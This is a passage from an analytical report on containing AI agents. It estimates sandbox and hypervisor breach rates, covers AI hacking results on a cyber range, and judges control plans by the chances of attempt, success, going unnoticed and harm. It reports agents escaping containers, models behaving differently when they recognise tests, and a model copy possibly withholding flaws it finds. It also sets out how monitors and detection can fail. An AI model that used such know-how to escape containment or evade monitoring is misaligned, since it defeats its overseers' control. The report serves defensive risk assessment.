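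*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models did original security research and built some of their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and nobody was responding to the attacks. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Because Zero Energy is a network, the result doesn't show that either model could escape from a hypervisor.

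Some evidence concerns isolation boundaries themselves. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports tests in which capable frontier models exploited known kinds of container weakness. For hypervisors, the best example is XSA-523, the Xen advisory credited to Claude. It describes flaws that people had missed for 11 years.

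AI may also be good at finding flaws unlike those in the historical record. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) argues that the leading models excel at spotting logic errors, where code runs as written but contradicts what its developer intended. Standard automated testing mostly looks for crashes and other mechanical faults. A boundary that has survived years of such testing could therefore still have many logic errors, in which case its past flaw rate would underestimate the future rate.

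METR measures a model's skill by how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error is that large, the true length could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours rather than 27.

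The tasks are mostly ordinary software work, and developing a new hypervisor escape may take a specialist far longer than 62 hours. An AI system could still develop one, because a search for flaws can be divided into many short searches, only one of which has to succeed.

### Cost per attempt

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), an article from an IT news site, reports that the fastest run overall cost about $50.

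Human research is much more expensive. Google paid about $43,000 for each kernel exploit in the early years of its bounty programme, and reportedly paid $250,000 for Januscape, enough to buy nearly 1,500 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The bounties are therefore no longer a good guide to who can afford to look for an escape. But escapes haven't necessarily become 1,500 times cheaper, because breaking into a simulated network and escaping from KVM are different tasks.

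Unlike an outside attacker, a contained system runs on computing that the operator pays for, and the operator can see how much it uses. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that used this many tokens would be conspicuous if its task were to tidy a spreadsheet, but might not be if it were working on a large research project.

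### Number and similarity of attempts

The Zero Energy results fit the earlier point that copies of one model tend to succeed or fail together. KBY Technologies reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above 78% with 95% confidence.

The choice of model may therefore matter more than the number of copies the operator runs. A hundred more attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol might all have failed, whereas a single copy of GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have been enough to breach the network. The multiplier can also jump when an operator replaces one model with the next. Anyone who had tested a similar network with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have recorded no breaches, and that record would have been useless for predicting how the network would hold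 up after the upgrade.

### Knowledge of the target

Xen, Linux, gVisor and Firecracker are all open source, so a model has probably learned from their code and past advisories during training. Few human researchers know all four well. A contained agent can also examine its surroundings from the inside, which an outside attacker can't do before breaking in.

An agent without internet access can't read advisories published after its training ended. If an operator takes 40 days to install a patch, human attackers can spend those 40 days studying the published flaw, but the agent would have to find it on its own. Slow patching is therefore less dangerous with a properly disconnected agent than with one that can go online.

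### Time available

Pwn2Own contestants can prepare for months before their half hour on stage, whereas the Zero Energy runs typically took one or two days with no preparation. Compared with those runs, defenders in the 2026 incidents were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra could have completed four runs of median length in the three days before AISI's monitoring raised an alert, and 17 in the 11 days before OpenAI began investigating.

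Giving every job a new microVM takes most of this time away, provided the agent can't leave notes for its successors.

### AI in attacks by people

In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once and that Google's discovery may have stopped them. According to SiliconANGLE, the criminals' own mistakes probably also interfered with the plan. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check on an administration tool, so it had nothing to do with isolation.

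Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used AI, based on the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. More careful criminals would have removed such traces, so earlier cases may well have gone unrecognised.

By autumn, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools were fast, thorough and cheap to run, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. It also describes the tools as noisy and easy to detect, though it would be less likely to learn of quieter attacks.

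For containment, this suggests a larger multiplier for misconfigurations, exposed passwords and old flaws than for unknown hypervisor flaws. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. An AI agent trying to escape could search just as thoroughly.

The trend among human attackers is much weaker evidence of how often contained systems will try to escape. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Crime figures don't measure whether an AI system itself has goals that conflict with its operator's.

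### What defenders gain from the same tools

Software suppliers are also using AI to find flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers the NCSC's annual report from early November. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. A British government pilot used AI to examine the government's own systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical.

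The kernel's developers published just under 200 CVEs a month in 2024 and 2025. If Horne was counting the same thing, the rate in October 2026 was more than five times as high. The Xen Project's advisories have risen less, to a little over twice their earlier yearly average. AI probably explains much of both increases, but its share can't be reliably separated from that of extra human effort.

A rise like this can mean that a product is becoming safer. The imaginary engine from the previous section acquires one escape-class flaw every two years. Each flaw goes undetected for 218 weeks on average, so the engine has about two undiscovered flaws at any time. If AI makes defenders five times as likely to find each flaw in any given week, the rate of published flaws jumps from 0.5 to 2.5 a year, then falls as the old flaws run out. Two years later it is about 0.7, and in the long run it returns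 to 0.5, because developers can't keep fixing more flaws than they create.

The share of time that the engine has at least one unpatched flaw eventually falls from 89% to 43%, so the engine becomes safer even though published flaws jump fivefold. The improvement is smaller if developers also introduce flaws faster, perhaps because AI helps them write more code. If they introduce flaws twice as fast, the share falls only to 68%.

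Faster discovery also makes fast patching more important. When defenders find flaws five times as fast, the 15 weeks spent developing and installing a fix make up 26% of a flaw's life instead of 7%.

### Whether attackers or defenders are ahead

The NCSC has argued both sides of whether AI favours attackers or defenders. In September its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, wrote that AI favours attackers for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument. An attacker's tool gets an immediate, clear signal of whether an attack worked, which makes attacks well suited to automation. Defenders often have no such signal, and a bad patch or firewall rule can bring down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each change.

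Six weeks later, the annual report predicted that defenders would keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what behaviour is acceptable.

Each argument seems right about a different part of the work. A defender's AI gets the same clear signal as an attacker's when it finds a flaw, so both should find flaws faster. Chismon's argument applies to installing the fix on a live system, which is the slow part. An operator who runs a sandbox for AI agents is better placed than most defenders, because a sandbox is easier to take offline and rebuild than a hospital's network.

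The figures on attacks are still inconclusive. In September and again in early November, Martin reported that suppliers were fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate without a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that it dated back to September. A few months without a reported rise in attacks are therefore weak evidence that defenders are winning, since attacks may already be increasing.

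KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. But Google Cloud's kernel fixes in spring 2026 took up to 63 days.

Very few cases show how soon attackers use a published sandbox flaw, and they conflict. The ESXi attackers of 2025 seem to have had their escape a year before the patch. For the Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor flaws of spring 2026, nobody had published a complete escape by late May. The NCSC expects AI to increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027, which would make slow patching more dangerous than the spring cases suggest.

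Defenders have a head start over people who rely on freely available models. AISI's work suggests that freely available models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to match the Zero Energy results during 2027. But this head start doesn't help a company contain its own newest model, because searches with older models may have missed flaws that the new one can find. The company could have a copy of the new model search the boundary first. Because the copy has much the same knowledge as the model being contained, its search should be more informative than a different model's, unless it withholds what it finds.

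### Whether the human rate is a floor

Some evidence supports treating the human rate as a minimum. Models have learned much of what human researchers have published, and they are improving quickly. AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on them.

The main objection is that a contained system lacks resources that human researchers have. A researcher can set up a private copy of a hypervisor, install any tool and crash the machine repeatedly without consequence. A contained agent may have only the machine it runs on, where a crash could alert the operator.

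*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only one of 18 models, Claude Mythos, broke into a live network. Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between Mythos and the weaker models. The weaker models had evidently lacked tools more than ability, so withholding tools may be an effective restriction. It may work less well on the newest models, because those on Zero Energy built or repaired some tools for themselves.

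There is less evidence about the effect of monitoring. The NCSC thinks that attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable, but nobody was monitoring the range. Defenders would also have to respond before the agent got through.

The human rate is a sensible minimum for misconfigurations and for known flaws that an operator hasn't patched, because exploiting those takes little private research. For unknown flaws in a patched hypervisor, an agent with few tools, little time and close supervision could well do worse than a human expert. An operator who multiplies the human rate by less than 1 should be able to name the restriction that justifies it and show that the restriction works.

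### Stating the adjustment as a range

Suppose an operator estimates from the human record that a skilled person inside a particular microVM would break out through an unknown flaw at a rate of 0.02 a year. The multipliers below are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Factor | Low | Reason for the low end | High | Reason for the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
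| Skill, cost and number of attempts | 2 | Xen advisories roughly doubled in 2026 | 10 | Kernel fixes rose fivefold, and the contained model may be better than those that found them |
| Knowledge of the target | 0.5 | The agent can't read new advisories | 2 | It knows the code and past flaws better than most experts |
| Time, tools and privacy | 0.1 | Each job gets a new machine, few tools and close supervision | 1 | The agent has months, a full set of tools and little supervision |
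| Flaws already fixed | 0.5 | Defenders' AI has removed about half, and the operator patches quickly | 1 | Patches arrive late, or earlier searches missed what this model can find |
| All four multiplied | 0.05 | | 20 | |

Skill, cost and number of attempts share a row because the rise in published flaws already reflects all three. Giving each a separate multiplier of 5 would produce a combined multiplier of 125 and count much of the same evidence three times.

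The product ranges from 0.05 to 20, so the adjusted rate is between 0.001 and 0.4 a year, and the chance of a breach within a year is between 0.1% and 33%. Reaching either end requires all four factors to be at their low ends or all at their high ends. If the factors are independent, their errors partly cancel out, and combining them on a logarithmic scale narrows the product's range to about 0.2 to 5, or a yearly chance of 0.4% to 10%. The wider range is safer if one cause could push several factors in the same direction. For example, a more capable model might be better at finding flaws and also need fewer tools.

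Time, tools and privacy contribute the most uncertainty. They are also the factors the operator can control and test, so better evidence about them would narrow the range more than another study of AI skill would.

Misconfigurations need a separate estimate. It's prudent to assume that a capable agent will find any open route out if it looks, so the estimate depends mainly on how often operators leave one open and needs no multiplier for skill.

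The range should also have a date on it. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time holds, the length of task that models can complete grows tenfold in a year. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation, and that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is likely to be out of date. An estimate for a contained system can go out of date even faster, on the day the operator installs a new model.

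## Judging an AI control plan that depends on containment

A plan for AI control may assume that an agent running in a sandbox can't affect anything outside it. Breach rates are evidence about how likely the sandbox is to fail, but the risk also depends on whether the agent tries to get out, whether anybody is watching, and what it would find outside.

Companies increasingly have to defend such claims to regulators. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of advanced AI should identify and report, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. One common format for this defense is a safety case, which Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes as a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably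 low.

### Making the claim specific

Judging a plan starts with identifying which boundary it relies on and what that boundary is supposed to block. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but that other safety claims need further evidence. A microVM may stop code from writing to the host's disk, but it won't stop an agent from misusing a password it was given. Plans also tend to name a product, such as Firecracker, when the boundary includes the whole trusted computing base, the network rules and every service the sandbox can reach (one such service was the weak point at OpenAI in July).

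The claim also has to specify which AI system the boundary will hold against. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's sandboxes hadn't become weaker, but the company now had reason to hold them to a higher standard.

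Whether a sandbox contains a model depends on the model's persistence as well as its ability. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox's limits, whereas a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. So a sandbox that had held the earlier models for a year might hardly have been tested.

In tests of hacking ability, the test environment must be more secure than the target inside it, according to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026). This comparison doesn't require a breach rate. If the agent's task is to find a flaw in a carefully checked encryption library, and the library sits in a container on an ordinary Linux machine, escaping the container may be easier than finding the flaw.

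A time limit greatly lowers the chance of failure. If the failure rate is steady, a boundary with a 10% chance of failing within a year has only a 0.4% chance of failing during a two-week project. A containment claim without an end date also covers models and flaws that don't exist yet. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when it tested earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

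A claim about containment should specify the configuration, because the same product can be safe in one setup and exposed in another. *AI Sandboxes* notes that a container's isolation depends on how the host is configured and where the image came from. Singapore AISI wants reports on AI tests to record the system's version, its environment, the task and the criteria for success. A containment plan needs a similar record that also lists which optional features are on, which network routes are open and who is allowed to change either.

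Finally, the plan should cover what happens if the boundary fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for situations where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An operator can similarly classify smaller breaches by how hard they are to reverse. For example, it can restore a damaged test database from a backup, but it can't recall data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

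A usable version of the claim might be, "For the next three months, this version of the model will not gain control of its host or reach any machine except these two servers, and if it does, the duty engineer will disconnect it within 30 minutes." People can check each part of this claim and know when it expires.

### Splitting the risk into four chances

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives three conditions for a serious loss of control. The AI system must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The report divides opportunity into the importance of the systems the AI deals with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it may take.

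For a plan that relies on a boundary, the same ideas lead to four chances:

- *a*, the chance that the system attempts a breach during the period
- *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds
- *u*, the chance that a successful breach goes unnoticed long enough to do harm
- *h*, the chance that what the system reaches permits serious harm

The risk is their product:

P(serious harm) = a × s × u × h

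Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so *u* should be estimated for breaches by a system skilled enough to get out. Monitoring may miss these more often than it misses ordinary accidents. An attempt doesn't have to be hostile, since the models in Irregular's tests apparently mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

Suppose a company wants to run a coding agent in a microVM for a year. The range for unknown flaws comes from the end of the previous section. The other figures are illustrative judgements.

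| Term | Low | High | What the breach record contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt (*a*) | 1% | 50% | Very little, because it depends on the model and the task |
| Success through an unknown flaw | 0.1% | 33% | A starting rate, which then needs adjusting for AI |
| Success through a route left open | 1% | 20% | Evidence that the cause is common, but no rate |
| Success by either route (*s*) | 1.1% | 46% | |
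| Unnoticed long enough (*u*) | 10% | 90% | Detection times from a few cases |
| Serious harm within reach (*h*) | 1% | 30% | Almost nothing |
| Risk over the year | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 16 | |

At the high end, the two routes to success combine to give 1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.2), or 46%. The top of the final range is more than 500,000 times the bottom. The extremes are possible because a model that is better at getting out could also be harder to notice.

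A control plan shouldn't rely on the model behaving well, so it makes sense to set *a* to 100%. AISI likewise concluded from its July incident that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. With *a* at 100%, the risk in the example ranges from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 8. A company estimating its overall risk can still use a lower value of *a* if it has evidence about the specific model doing the specific kind of work.

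The evidence for *u* is thin and probably too favourable. Detection took days to months in the 2026 cases, but these are all breaches that somebody eventually found. The time available for detection also depends on the harm. A monitor that needs three days might stop a month-long intrusion, but it wouldn't prevent an agent from copying a password, which could take seconds.

An operator can work out much of *h* without historical data by listing what each credential gives access to and what each reachable machine can do. This list can't settle *h* completely, because the outcome can also depend on what other people do. In AISI's most serious case, it depended on whether a stranger would approve the agent's malicious code.

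The example also helps an operator decide what to fix. If the low figures are right, open routes account for nearly all of *s*, and closing them cuts the risk elevenfold. If the high figures are right, closing them only lowers *s* from 46% to 33%, because the hypervisor is a serious weakness too. Reducing *h* to a tenth of its value cuts the risk tenfold in both cases, so an operator can be confident in that improvement without knowing how good the hypervisor is.

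Even a good estimate doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. AI companies' safety frameworks typically don't set explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The company in the example would have to choose its own limit, and it should do so before calculating the risk, so that it isn't tempted to pick one the plan can meet.

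### Whether anyone should rely on containment

Some researchers doubted containment long before AI systems were capable enough to need much of it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) described containment as the very challenging task of stopping an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-level abilities, from tampering with its surroundings without permission, while keeping what testers observe trustworthy. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) went further and concluded that powerful AI systems cannot be contained.

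Alfonseca and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that perfect containment is impossible. They assume that it requires a procedure that can tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people. To show that no such procedure exists, they take any program T and build a new program that runs T safely, then does something harmful once T has finished. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, so a procedure that always recognised harmful programs could also tell whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

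The proof is sound but has little bearing on sandboxes. As *On Controllability of AI* acknowledges, it covers only the problem of judging arbitrary programs. An enforcement boundary such as a sandbox doesn't have to judge the program inside it, but as a result it blocks useful actions along with harmful ones.

Long-hidden flaws, such as the 11-year-old one in Xen, are a better argument for the same conclusion. A system that searches for flaws better than anyone before it could find ways out that aren't in any count of past breaches, and no number of years without a recorded breach can rule this out. The problem is also less distant than it once seemed. *The AGI Containment Problem* said it could be many decades before a worrying system existed. Ten years later, agents at OpenAI escaped from their containers, and *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a new isolation design, cites work in which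 agents also got out of virtual machines.

The best reply is that an imperfect boundary can still be worth having. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) argues that developers are unlikely to build a safe system at the first attempt, so they need protection while they correct mistakes. It also argues that ordinary cybersecurity tools could substantially reduce the risk of an escape. In the example above, lowering *s* from 46% to 5% would make serious harm about nine times less likely. But this reply fails for a system so capable that *s* stays close to 100% whatever the operator does. A plan for such a system would have to rely on leaving almost nothing harmful within its reach, or on not running it.

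Mathematical proof could eventually strengthen the boundary itself. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a layer that handles an AI's requests to the outside world and is proven to refuse forbidden ones, whatever the AI is trying to do. The proof doesn't cover flaws in the sandbox, operating system or hardware underneath, so the paper also recommends ordinary isolation.

The evidence best fits a more moderate position, that containment is useful for a limited time or up to a certain level of model ability. AISI's Zero Energy network held against an older model but not against newer ones, and sandboxes very likely have similar limits.

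Finding the limit before a model crosses it is difficult. Singapore AISI warns that the worst behaviour seen in a test is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that some models can now recognise tests and behave differently in them. An operator could therefore get reassuring results from a series of tests on a model that is already past the limit.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a partial answer: paying for a deliberate search. An operator sets a budget, for example $10,000, and tells agents to look for weaknesses in the environment. If the agents find none within that budget, the operator treats the environment as secure enough for the purpose, though Abdelnabi and colleagues are clear that this is no guarantee. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so $10,000 would buy about 60 such runs, which may be fewer than the agent will have during the real project.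 The budget should at least match the computing that the contained system will use, and the operator should repeat the search for each new model.

Another objection is to base rates rather than to containment. Every setup has its own software, settings, model and task, so a rate from one may mean little in another. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour in its 122 runs would be elsewhere. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that computer security keeps changing, so measurements go out of date as fast as people find and patch flaws. Singapore AISI calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

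These are good reasons to distrust a single precise figure, but anyone who approves a sandbox has in effect decided that *s* is low enough. Without base rates from the record, they are relying on intuition. An operator can also work out some of the differences between setups, as the Qubes team does when it checks each Xen advisory against its own configuration.

The causes of breaches carry over from one setup to another better than the rates do. Flaws in outside suppliers' components, late patches and open network routes turn up in desktop systems, cloud services and AI tests. An operator can address these causes even if it trusts none of the rates.

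### Design choices and their costs

Switching off features the agent doesn't need removes whole groups of flaws, including ones nobody has found yet. In August 2026 the UK's NCSC published interim advice on AI agents. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it recommends blocking all network access by default and permitting only the connections the task requires. The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the AI model runs locally.

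Containment makes an AI system less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sandboxing an effective way to limit harm but notes that it also keeps a system from doing some tasks directly. The top level of the NCSC's scale is especially limiting for a company that rents its AI over the internet, because the company would probably have to switch to a freely available, less capable model. After its July incident, OpenAI removed shared services that might have been vulnerable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of workloads had to wait until the company had moved them to upgraded environments.

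The case for fast patching is stronger now that AI is finding flaws faster. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, addresses that increase and still describes effective security controls as the best defence. Fast patching interrupts work, and the occasional update breaks something. An operator can reduce both problems by rebuilding sandboxes automatically from a tested image.

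An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. Layered security boundaries help more when they share fewer components. Two containers on one kernel add much less protection than a container inside a virtual machine. The NCSC's scale for isolating an agent's computing ends with dedicated hardware, which also removes the risk to other customers' work on the same machine.

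*Airlock* aims to keep the rules and the activity logs safe even after an agent has taken over both its sandbox and the host's operating system. It puts them in a separate virtual machine whose memory the processor hides from the host. The sandbox and the separate virtual machine then no longer share the hypervisor as a weakness, but they still share the processor.

Extra layers take time to build and can slow the agent down. They also contain flaws, as *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, points out. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues that containers and microVMs suit developers' own machines poorly because they require extra privileges, system images and startup time. The alternative it proposes adds only about 5 milliseconds when a program starts. But it relies on the host's Linux kernel to enforce its rules, so a serious kernel flaw could defeat it along with any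 container on the same machine. It would therefore work better as an addition to a microVM than as a replacement for one.

**Configuration checks** probably offer more protection for the effort than any other measure, since a test from inside the sandbox can reveal an open route in minutes. Such a test might have prevented most of the cases that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. The NCSC advises organisations to check their configurations regularly, because an agent could discover a mistake before its operator does. The main difficulty is having the discipline to repeat the checks after every change. Preferably, someone other than the person who set up the boundary should do them, because that person may repeat the same misunderstanding.

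**Little of value within reach.** The NCSC counts every credential an agent can use towards the damage it could do. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire quickly. A separate service can also add a password to the agent's request without showing it to the agent. Since its July incident, OpenAI has reduced its systems' permanent permissions.

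This measure works however the breach happens, but it slows everyday work because agents stop more often to ask for access and staff have to prepare copies of data with the sensitive parts removed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains, as quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance*.

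A control plan that depends on containment also needs a prepared response to a breach. Stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC wants operators to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the AI model as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agent, its supporting systems and the model should run separately where possible, which makes it easier to disconnect one from the others. Investigators also need logs that the agent can't alter. An easy precaution is to run new experiments during office hours, when people are there to notice problems, and to move to nights and weekends only after the controls have worked.

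OpenAI's new rules give an idea of the drawbacks of a fuller response. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI stops an activity if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. This will also stop some harmless work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

Being unprepared was also expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face breach at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* says one large run didn't restart until 28 August.

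If the risk is still too high after all this, the operator can give the agent less to do. The six agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC as saying that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.
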